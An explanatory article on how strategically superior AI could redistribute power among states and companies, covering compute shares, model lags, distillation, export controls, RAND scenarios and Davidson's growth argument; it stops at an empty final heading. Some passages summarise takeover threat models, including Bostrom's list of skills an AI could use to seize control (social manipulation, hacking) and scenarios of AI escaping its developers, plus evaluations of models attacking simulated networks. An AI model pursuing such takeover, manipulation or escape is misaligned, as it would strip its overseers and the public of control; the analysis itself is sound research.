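# How the distribution of strategically superior AI could change power among states, firms and interest groups

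## When does an advantage in AI become a strategic one?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could shift power among states, among firms and among groups within a society. Researchers in international relations, economics and AI governance often study whether one holder of very capable AI could outmanoeuvre, out-produce or disarm everyone else, leaving them dependent on its restraint. No country or company has reached such a position, so the arguments rest mainly on theory, formal models and historical comparison. Decisions in 2026 to restrict access to some AI systems added a few real cases.

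Suppose two countries have economies of the same size. The first gives AI to its office workers, making them 20% more productive. If office work accounts for half of the economy, national output rises by about 10%. The second gives AI to its foreign ministry, general staff and trade negotiators. Its output may not rise at all, but it begins to out-plan every rival government. It anticipates their moves, identifies the members of an opposing coalition who are easiest to win over, and has a response ready when a crisis begins.

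An advantage in AI is strategic when it changes what its holder can make others do or prevent them from doing. A country that uses AI software to grow its economy by 10% has a productivity advantage. Its gain is absolute, because it is better off whatever happens elsewhere. Its neighbours can buy cheaper services from it, and if they install the same software, their economies also grow by 10% and the ranking stays the same. A country that uses AI to plan better than other governments has a relative gain, which would disappear if they all acquired the same system, although some benefit might remain through better diplomacy.

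The line between an ordinary advantage and a strategic one can move. The political scientist Robert Powell showed in a 1991 formal model that states have good reason to resent a partner's larger share of the gains when the partner could turn that share into force against them, and much less reason when war would be too damaging to be an option. Civilian improvements can also have strategic effects. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of the marine chronometer, which was meant to help merchant ships find their longitude. Navies used it too, and countries that had been safe from European fleets no longer were. Very large differences in wealth can have a similar effect without any new weapon. This is the concern behind what the research organisation RAND calls a "decisive economic advantage", an early lead that becomes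 lasting and self-reinforcing.

### AGI, superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

The best-known milestones in the debate, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, describe an AI's abilities without comparing it with its rivals. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, uses AGI to mean AI systems that can reach human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia* (2026), in Il Quotidiano del Sud, attributes to Stokes a definition of superintelligence as AI that would far exceed human ability in practically every field. There may be no clear step between the two. Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind treat the transition from AGI to superintelligence as part of a continuum, whose theoretical endpoint they call Universal AI.

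Experts also disagree about what AGI means. At a workshop of the Federation of American Scientists (2026), policymakers and security specialists broadly agreed that increasingly capable and autonomous AI could endanger economies, national security and global stability, and that these dangers do not depend on a single technological milestone. The term is also weak for analysing power, because it does not describe one actor's lead over another. If every major government obtained AGI in the same month, none would gain on the others through possession alone.

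In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote of a "decisive strategic advantage". *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* quotes his definition, under which an actor has this advantage when its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Whether a technology meets that standard depends on what rivals have. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology capable of dominating the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A battalion with machine guns could have beaten any army of that time, but nearly every state now has them.

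Bostrom's definition refers to what an actor could do. A country with a decisive strategic advantage might never use it, but other countries would still have to take it into account. The definition is also very demanding. A country whose AI lets it dictate terms to its neighbours, but not to a nuclear-armed great power, does not meet it, though the neighbours still have reason to worry.

Bostrom also separated strategy from production. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of his chapter on "cognitive superpowers", lists six skills that would help an AI take control of the world: amplifying its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Strategizing means achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition. Economic productivity is included only as a way to make money for the takeover. All six are relative to other agents nearby,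 so an AI that plans brilliantly has no strategizing superpower if the others plan equally well.

### Strategically superhuman agents

A later forum post, *Not all capabilities will be created equal* (benwr, early 2025), argues that people who fear an irreversible loss of human control should watch for "strategically superhuman" AI agents, defined as those "better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action". An agent is a system that pursues goals by taking actions over time. The best groups of humans here are the people who run the most capable companies, armed forces and governments.

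Under present conditions, benwr suggests, strategic ability includes at least the following:

- accurate models and predictions of the world in some broad domain, especially of individual people and groups;
- social skills, among them persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition building;
- planning and gathering resources over several years, with the flexibility to change course.

Such an agent would not have to be an AGI. If it could not physically solve a Rubik's Cube, for example, it could pay or persuade someone to do it. Fast progress in AI research also does not guarantee strategic skill. An AI that improved itself in a very rapid loop would get little live practice with people, and benwr considers it possible, though implausible, that it might not reach superhuman strategic ability with realistic resources.

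Readers who commented on *Not all capabilities will be created equal* saw problems with measuring AI against "the best groups of humans". People who use AI also plan better, which raises the standard, so AI could become very powerful without passing it. benwr accepted this in principle but expected AI agents to be able to adopt most of the methods that strengthen people, with exceptions such as brain-computer interfaces. Another reader imagined a badly designed agent with little money, running on a laptop, and doubted that humanity would have lost anything. The reply was that such an agent is strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to act on the scale of the most capable human groups.

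That reply makes the concept useful for comparing countries, because the same model could be a strategic asset for a great power and little more than a source of good advice for a poor state. It also makes the threshold hard to detect, since testing the model alone would not measure the money and authority behind it. benwr concedes that the term is as vague as "AGI" and offers no measurements. Pruet and colleagues, who interviewed senior figures in American national security, list as an open technical question what would enable AI to surpass people at devising strategy and negotiating.

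Out-planning an opponent would involve having a longer horizon, which is the number of successive decisions whose consequences a planner can reliably evaluate with its available time, information and compute (processing power). Many operations contain traps, moves that look attractive but turn out badly several steps later. Suppose that a new arrangement of supply lines looks efficient for five steps but strands an army at the sixth. A staff that sees four or five steps ahead will accept it, while one that sees six will refuse it and can set the same trap for an opponent who sees only five. In this case, a one-step improvement changes the outcome only if it extends the staff's horizon from five steps to six. Setting traps becomes attractive when a planner gains a lot if the trap succeeds and loses little if it fails.

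This is theory, with no measured case behind it, and a government that knows it is the weaker planner can keep reserves against surprises. But it is relevant to the disagreement about whether small leads in AI matter. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article of April 2026, argues that AI develops continuously and that no single threshold confers a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one. Pruet and colleagues leave the question open. They consider one case in which capability improves gently as resources grow, another in which it jumps, and an intermediate case of "spiky" AI with extraordinary ability in narrow areas such as cybersecurity. The trap example complicates the gradual view, because even a smooth rise in planning ability can abruptly change what one side can do to the other.

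### From capability to power

A capable AI system gives its holder power only when someone uses it. CNAS's Stokes argues that neither the United States nor China would become dominant automatically by building AGI. The state would have to apply AGI to specific valuable tasks, and AGI would have to perform them at a reasonable cost compared with the alternatives. He adds that turning AGI into power could sometimes prove unworkable.

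A country that uses AI for planning could fail to gain a strategic advantage at any of several steps. Its system must first predict foreign governments' behaviour well enough to improve on experienced diplomats' judgement. If a useful answer takes a month of computing on the country's largest cluster, the ministry may do better to hire more analysts. Even if the system produces good answers with little computing, ministers still have to read, believe and act on them before the opportunity passes. Many of the people Pruet and colleagues interviewed considered this last step decisive. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, said that AI's military impact depends mainly on how armed forces assimilate it, and compared a military that cannot do so to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

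The present scale of computing gives some support to this caution. The OpenAI group estimates that the United States had roughly more than five million specialised AI chips in early 2026, enough to generate several times the text of all the books ever written in one day. Yet the group judged that output on this scale could not yet change the foundations of national power, because either AI was not capable enough or nobody had found the right methods. This is only a judgement, but OpenAI sells AI and has no obvious reason to play down its effects. The group compares this stage to the early use of electricity, when factory owners installed it as a direct substitute for their central source of mechanical power. It also acknowledges that a new generation of models could suddenly change its assessment.

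They propose measuring the institutional part of the chain by Compute Mobilization Latency, the time between a political decision to use computing for a national purpose and that capacity running. In a crisis, a country with many scattered data centres could be slower by this measure than a rival with fewer machines but closer ties between its computing and its armed forces. In *The Race to What*, Bauschard (2026) makes a related objection to arguments for an AI race. He asks how a marginal lead in a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) would lead to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, alliances, logistics and public finances should be treated as secondary.

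Where an advantage in AI does become a strategic one, CNAS expects this to happen through five mechanisms. Stokes assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and then engages in what he calls "informed speculation", so he presents the mechanisms as possibilities and does not estimate the size of their effects.

An advantage in AI could become a strategic one in three ways. The first is economic growth and productive capacity, which would give a state more to spend on everything else. The second is influence over the global information environment. A country whose AI systems answer questions for people abroad has some influence over what they learn, so Stokes wants Washington to offer other countries alternatives that are compatible with democracy. The third is new military capability. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, also thinks it likely that a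 nation with AGI would gain military advantages, but treats their exact nature as a separate question.

The two remaining mechanisms can easily take power away from the leader. One is large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions. The other is the political effects of AGI. Stokes recommends programmes to cushion its impact on society so that cohesion does not deteriorate at home and abroad. A government could lead in AI and still become weaker, for instance if mass unemployment turned its citizens against it, and this would not show up in a ranking of countries by the quality of their models.

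### Dependence on goodwill

So far the measure has been what the stronger party can do. The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a way to describe the weaker party's situation. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at any time without needing anyone's permission. A slave whose master is kind and may never give a cruel order is therefore still unfree. Pettit rejects the common view that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them, which would count this slave as free, or nearly so.

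In Philip Pettit's account, one party dominates another when it can interfere arbitrarily in choices that the other is otherwise in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the interfering party to take account of the interests and opinions of those it affects. Domination does not require actual harm, but it still burdens the dominated party. A slave with a kind master, for example, has every reason to flatter him, study his moods and avoid requests that might annoy him.

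A state depends on another's goodwill when the other could harm it at will and is held back only by its own preferences. A government in that position might drop a tariff or a military alliance before anyone had threatened it, and an outside observer would see no coercion. Many strategic advantages leave the weaker state able to respond with serious harm of its own, for example because it has an army, an ally or a product that the stronger state needs. Such a state can be pressured, but it does not depend on goodwill alone.

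Some philosophers of liberty, among them Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, object that freedom depends on how probable interference is. They would say that a slave whose kind master is very unlikely to interfere has much more freedom than Pettit admits. Pettit replies that people cannot make themselves free by ingratiating themselves with the powerful, even if flattery lowers the risk of interference. The two views may differ less for a country than for the slave, because states plan over decades and the preferences of foreign governments and companies change. If a friendly power had a 2% chance of turning hostile in any given year, independently of other years, the chance of it turning hostile at least once in thirty years would be about 45%. Even a country that cares only about probabilities would therefore want some protection that did not depend on its patron's goodwill.

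### The assumption of control

Most writing on AI and the balance of power assumes that whoever holds the AI also controls it. This assumption lets analysts treat AI as one more instrument of a government or company, like a navy or a bank. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, distinguishes the danger of global tyranny by a single unconstrained actor in control of AI from the danger of losing control to a rogue superintelligence.

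Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warns both that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger and that increasingly autonomous AI could escape human control. In reply, Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI that became strong enough to overwhelm every other source of national strength. The strategically superhuman agents that benwr describes raise the same difficulty. Unless such an agent has goals compatible with human interests, or people can understand and limit its capabilities, the agent holds the advantage, even over the state that built it.

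Control can also be partial. A general staff that does not fully trust its planning system will check the plans by hand and lose some of the speed that made the system valuable. Il Quotidiano del Sud reports that Stokes sees at least a theoretical common interest between Washington and Beijing in keeping AGI under control, since an uncontrolled AGI could harm both. Weaker countries share that interest, because a government's promise of restraint means little to them if that government cannot vouch for what its AI will do.

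## Who holds the most capable AI, and how fast does it spread?

American companies own most of the world's AI compute and build the strongest models. China is second in both, and no other country is close. A country's position depends on its compute, its own frontier models, its ability to produce AI chips and its permission to use the best models built elsewhere. It can be strong in one of these and weak in another. Chinese companies' models are close to the best American ones, for example, but the companies have far less compute and rely heavily on American chips.

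### Compute and chips

As of May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%, according to Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations. These clusters are large groups of GPUs, the processors that train and run most AI, working together. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures of this kind for China as lower bounds because they include only systems that outsiders have verified.

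Later figures for China's share are lower. *Geopolitics of AI*, a tracker from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China, including chips that China makes itself. The estimate relies on customs records and counts chips by destination, not by cluster, so it does not show that China's share fell after May 2025.

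Counting by owner lowers China's share again. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. This count leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership data but measures the electricity the chips draw, which puts China's share at around 11%.

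Each count by country therefore gives the United States at least a fivefold lead. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, wrote in December 2026 that the United States had roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, which is closer to the count by owner. The unit used, the "H100-equivalent", is also imperfect. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that it compares a chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. Peak speed is a poor guide to memory or the links between chips, which matter a great deal for running AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* took both into account and found that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6-fold.

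The amount of new AI computing power sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that pace, roughly half of all the AI computing power ever sold is less than nine months old, so a country that stopped buying chips would soon fall far behind. In the long run, production matters more than current stock, and the gap between the United States and China is wider in production. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

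American companies design most AI chips but do not manufacture them. A single Taiwanese foundry fabricates the majority of the chips in AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes a yearly index of AI. An attack on Taiwan or a blockade would therefore hurt American AI as well. Epoch AI nevertheless estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

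Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. AI chips need a very fast kind of memory that China cannot yet make in quantity. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte, giving it about 99 times the output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it gets domestically, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

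### Models, and permission to use them

According to Segal's figures, American organisations produced forty notable AI models in 2024, Chinese organisations fifteen and European organisations three. These totals do not measure quality. To compare quality, researchers usually estimate the lag between a leading model reaching some level of performance and a follower reaching it.

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, its aggregate measure of model ability. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, reached 158.2. The margins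 of error for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 overlap, so the gap between them is uncertain.

80,000 Hours instead compares countries, and estimates from dozens of tests that the best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind American ones. That gap is longer than the four-month gap for open models, although the leading open models are Chinese. China may have fallen further behind between May and December, or the two comparisons may use different tests.

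The main public evidence on hacking skills alone is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, China's open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025. It regards the network comparison as weaker evidence because it had far fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also lacked the active defenders a well-protected company would have.

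It is not clear that the gap kept closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks in October 2026. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found the newer Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. AISI had warned that its July result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April.

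All of these lags compare models that testers could obtain. If a company keeps a stronger model for its own use, the real lag is longer than the published one. Epoch AI lists one Google DeepMind model, the AI Co-Mathematician, as unreleased.

The developer of a closed model can refuse a customer because the model runs on computers the developer controls. Segal warns that technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. Governments can also intervene, as with the June 2026 order on model access. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, because copies remain on private machines. A country can therefore count on hacking capabilities roughly four to seven months behind the frontier without anyone's consent, as long as somebody keeps publishing open models and the country has the chips to run them.

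### Why a lag in months is not yet a lag in power

If China had the same model as the United States but one-sixteenth of the compute, the United States could run 16 copies for every one that China set to work on software, intelligence reports or weapon designs. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made this argument when it predicted that China would probably match American models that year. Going by 80,000 Hours' figures, China had not done so by December 2026, but the argument about compute does not depend on the prediction.

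Extra copies of a model help more when the work can be divided among them. Sixteen times as many agents can search sixteen times as much code for flaws, but a foreign minister who asks sixteen copies of a model for advice may get much the same answer from each. For the planning discussed earlier, a slightly better model could be more useful than many copies of a weaker one, so a small lag in capability might matter even between countries with equal compute.

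The value of a one-month lead also depends on how fast AI is improving. In the first months of 2026, the average gap between open and closed models was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the gap looks twice as long by one company's progress as it does by Epoch AI's four-month average. In an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research, six months could bring as much progress as once took years. Growth models can help estimate how far diffusion would offset such a lead.

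In cybersecurity, AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. How much a country gains from a six-month lead therefore depends partly on whether it uses the time to repair systems such as its power grid.

Some attackers, however, have little need for a frontier model. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Older weaknesses stay useful to attackers as long as people are slow to install updates, and a small state or criminal group can exploit them with a model that is months out of date.

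Open-weight models can also be cheap to run. In AISI's network test, one full-length attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. An attempt with DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost only $1.19, although it did not get as far. Such models narrow the gap between small and large states in what they can do, but much less in how often they can do it, because ten thousand attempts still require ten thousand times the compute of one.

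### How capability spreads

Publication is the most open way for AI capabilities to spread. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, released a model that rivalled the best American ones and said it had cost $6 million to train. By the end of that month, Epoch AI had published an explanation of how DeepSeek's R1 model worked and how it matched OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Rivals could then study the method, including the American companies that DeepSeek had nearly caught. Publishing a model's weights as well spares others the expense of training it, and most leading Chinese companies do this with their best models.

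A company can also learn from a closed model without seeing its weights. In distillation, it asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Anthropic's Claude models in three months. The two companies compete, so Anthropic has an interest in the subject, but other researchers also think distillation has a large effect. 80,000 Hours reports that, judging by compute alone, China should be about 13 months behind the United States. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that distillation closes roughly half of the gap between American and Chinese models, which would account for most of the difference between 13 months and the observed six and a half. These estimates are rough and may share assumptions. Distillation requires a better model to copy, so it is a poor way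 to take the lead.

Skilled researchers who change employers or return home can take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and a growing number of them stay there to work. Segal puts the share trained in China at close to 50%, but adds that the United States attracts the most talented researchers.

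Theft could be the fastest way for the most capable AI to spread. The RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) observes that a model and the tools for using it are mainly software, which is easy to copy. In a hypothetical scenario, it includes stolen weights among the ways AGI could spread widely. A thief who obtained a frontier model's weights would not lag behind its developer on that model, but would still need enough compute to use it on a large scale.

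### What slows the spread

The cost of compute keeps most countries from building the most capable AI before any law does. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 GPUs and that some experts expect the largest projects to need millions by 2030. But once someone has reached a level of ability, it becomes cheaper to match. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer GPUs matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. As a result, the newest capabilities are becoming more concentrated, though they spread to almost anyone who wants them within about a year.

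Secrecy also slows imitation. If a company publishes neither its model's weights nor its methods, rivals have to develop their own. If it also uses the model only internally, rivals cannot train their own models on its outputs, a technique called distillation. The company gives up sales by withholding a model, so it is most likely to do so when the model is dangerous or very useful for its own research.

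Export controls are the most deliberate obstacle to AI's spread. CSIS argues that their real target is advanced AI, which the United States tries to restrain by limiting compute. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. American rules have also banned sales of high-speed memory to China since December 2024. Weak software also holds China back. Epoch AI describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training.

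Chinese companies still obtain a lot of American computing power. They bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards just under the export limits in 2026, 80,000 Hours reports, and others smuggled in better chips. Renting is the largest channel. American rules generally let Chinese customers use chips in data centres abroad, subject to some restrictions and screening, Epoch AI explains. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each carrying 15 hard drives of training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 servers they had rented there and fly home with it.

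The controls have some effect despite these gaps. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits, and Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the controls have failed, but his company would profit from their removal. The 80,000 Hours presenter thinks AI development may have to slow down for safety, and cites China's dependence on American chips to argue that the United States has room to do so. The chip production figures do not depend on either position, and they suggest that the controls work better on manufacturing than on access.

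Policy can reverse much of this effect. In January 2026, the United States approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips. CFR estimates that three million H200s in one year would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028 or 2029. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying them, to protect the Chinese chip industry. That leaves the companies with less compute now, but it could make China less dependent on American permission later.

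### Possible distributions

If AI became much more capable, it might be held by one state, two states or several, by a company, by almost everyone or by nobody. Pavel and colleagues wrote eight scenarios after a literature review and 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts. They define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task that people can. They chose the scenarios for the size of their effects and do not offer them as predictions.

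| Effect of AGI development | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthens the United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Strengthens US adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage (China) |
| Weakens both | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing (war) |

In The New '90s, the United States holds the most advanced AGI. Its government takes direct control of development because AI favours attackers, and decides who else may have the technology. Rival states are more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in using it. China's present lag is only about six and a half months, but compute alone would predict 13, so an American government that stopped distillation might come close to the scenario's starting conditions.

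In the Cold War 2 scenario, AGI remains so expensive that only large companies and states can build it, and the United States and China develop roughly equivalent systems even though each tries to deny resources to the other. Today, the two countries have roughly equivalent models but not equivalent compute. Whether the distribution moves towards parity depends partly on how many of AI's tasks require running many copies of a system.

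In the coalition scenario, organisations in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI. The allied democracies still gain an advantage because they adopt it faster and jointly restrict access to chips. The scenario assumes that AGI favours neither attack nor defence. It also requires allies to have something to contribute, but Europe 2031 assumes that Europe will have only about 5% of global compute that year, compared with 15% for China and 11% for all other countries outside the United States.

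A company could hold the strongest system without any state owning it. RAND's grid does not list this case separately because it sorts outcomes by their effect on states. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But the company with the best model may not own the computers it runs on. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon. The leading developers do not use most of the world's AI compute, though Epoch AI thinks their share could grow much larger within a few years.

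AGI would spread widely if it became cheap, as in The Wild Frontier. In that scenario, chips are easy to get, weights leak or are released openly, and states exhaust their resources on opponents ranging from other states to criminals and political radicals. In a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, AI spreads with less upheaval, as training data runs short, progress at the frontier stalls and small local models catch up. By 2029, the result could be broad access and greater resilience, or a wave of cyberattacks that destroys trust.

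A 2026 RAND paper argues that powerful AI is already widely dispersed. Millions of models and agents copy themselves easily, work fast and remember a great deal, and together they can do things that no single model can. The author calls this a collective superintelligence and concludes that governments must look beyond a few leading laboratories. This use of "superintelligence" is broader than usual, since no single system has to outperform people at most tasks. The argument fits the evidence on open weights well as a warning about misuse. It is less informative about strategic advantage, because millions of agents with different owners pursue no common plan. Someone who could coordinate a large number of them would have that advantage, but would need a great deal of compute to do it.

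The last possibility is that nobody holds AGI. In The AGI Coup, one actor leads development, but the United States and its adversaries all lose power, as they would if the AI escaped its developer's control. In The Corked Bottle, a serious accident leads to a treaty that limits AGI and opens data centres to international monitors. The United States and China sign it and quietly evade it. The treaty works at all only because AGI remains difficult or expensive to build, which leaves few places to inspect. If AGI ever reached consumer hardware within a year, as today's models do, inspectors would have to search almost everywhere.

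## Can an early lead grow into lasting economic dominance?

If two economies both grow by 3% a year, the larger one stays ahead by the same proportion. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and at equal growth rates it would still be about eight times as large in a century. A head start in AI could raise one country's income for a while without changing this pattern. For a small lead to become a large one, AI would have to change how growth works so that the leading economy keeps growing faster than the others.

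In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* (August 2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argues that AGI might turn an early lead into lasting economic dominance. He takes AGI to include the automation of physical as well as mental work. A country with such AI could spend its output on more AI and robots. These additional workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more of them, so the growth rate would keep rising. A country further along this path would grow faster than one behind it, so the gap between them would widen even if neither did anything hostile.

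Suppose, purely for illustration, that a country's economy doubles in the first 12 months after it obtains AGI, then again in 6 months, then in 3, then in 1.5. A second country of the same size follows the same path but starts a year later.

| Month | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 18 | 4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 21 | 8 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 1.8 | 8.7 |

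If every doubling had taken 12 months, the leader would have stayed exactly twice as large from month 12 onwards, but with accelerating growth the same one-year delay produces a nearly ninefold gap.

However, the delay never gets longer. The follower also reaches 16 times its original size, in month 34.5. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, output would become infinite by month 24, so real growth must slow at some point. A follower that is still free to grow then catches up. Whether the gap lasts depends on what the leader does with its advantage before then.

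Davidson makes the same point with larger numbers. A country whose economy is 50% bigger than another's is 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of about 3%. If both economies eventually doubled every two years, a 14-year lead would equal seven doublings, making the leader's economy 128 times as large. He calls his conclusions tentative and acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

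Davidson argues that a leading country could stay dominant after its rivals matched its technology if it had already claimed most of the energy available in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest would have far more energy than all others combined. He is less sure that space could create dominance in the first place. A country with 60% of world output might manage to claim only 60% of the new resources, especially if other governments foresaw the consequences of letting it take more. This part of the argument rests on physics and conjecture, and no historical case is close enough to test it.

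### Trade, copying and the effort to prevent it

Countries that trade with each other share in each other's growth, so the relevant comparison is between trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off while the other countries kept trading, their combined economy would be three times as large and, under accelerating growth, would outgrow the American one. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

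He thinks AI could take the United States past that mark. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's also rose eightfold, the American share would go from 25% to about 72%. The same increase would give China two-thirds. The comparison is loose, since Britain's rise took four centuries and ended at only 8%. A bloc would have less far to go, since the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce about half of world output.

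Even a bloc of that size would find it expensive to stop trading. No country can make advanced chips alone, and the United States would have to rediscover ASML's know-how. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would keep that share. If its economy then doubled every year, it would make up the loss in about 19 months. It could also use the threat of a break to negotiate terms of trade that preserved its lead.

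Davidson takes copying more seriously as an obstacle. Suppose that American companies have the best AI, while most of the world's factories and workers remain abroad. The companies would earn the most by selling their AI to German manufacturers, for example. The AI would show German workers how to build robots with the machines they already had, and German engineers could then take the robots apart and copy them. To prevent this, Washington would have to forbid sales that made Americans richer. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely to try is a bloc of the United States and its allies, which would tighten today's chip controls against authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try.

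Such a bloc could itself split, with some allies outgrowing the rest. Davidson imagines a hundred people with equal shares of the economy, of whom 51 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Nothing then prevents 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a common ideology or some enforceable commitment could hold the winners together. Without one, the smaller allies would have helped make themselves dependent on the goodwill of the largest.

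A single company would find it easier than a country to refuse sales that helped its rivals, but it would start with much less physical capital. Davidson supposes that a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of factories and robots and has nine months before others catch up. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of productive capital, so the company's capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's in that time. He expected doubling to take about a year just after AGI and judged the outcome plausible but unlikely. He later thought it somewhat more plausible, because the company might have AI much stronger than AGI by the time it began to build.

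Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, replied that Davidson overestimated how much rivals could gain by copying. Spies, departing employees and engineers who dismantle a rival's products all work at human speed. If a competitor needs six months to copy a machine while the leader's AI makes progress at 100 times the normal rate, the leader will have made 50 years' worth of progress by the time the copy is ready. Leaks would also become rarer, because AI systems would do the sensitive research and few people, if any, would know enough to pass it on. Kokotajlo also doubted that hosting the factories would protect a country. European colonisers built railways and mines across Africa and India, but much of the benefit went to Europe.

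Davidson answered that followers would use AI too. If AI makes invention 100 times faster, it should speed up copying at least as much, since the copier has the finished product to work from. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how good the followers' AI will be. Davidson's answer is convincing if Germany can rent AI nearly as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo's argument is convincing if Germany has only human engineers, or has models six months old when AI is improving enormously every six months. The lags measured in 2026 cannot settle which situation followers will face, because Chinese developers could still use and imitate the best American models at that time.

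### How RAND models a growing lead

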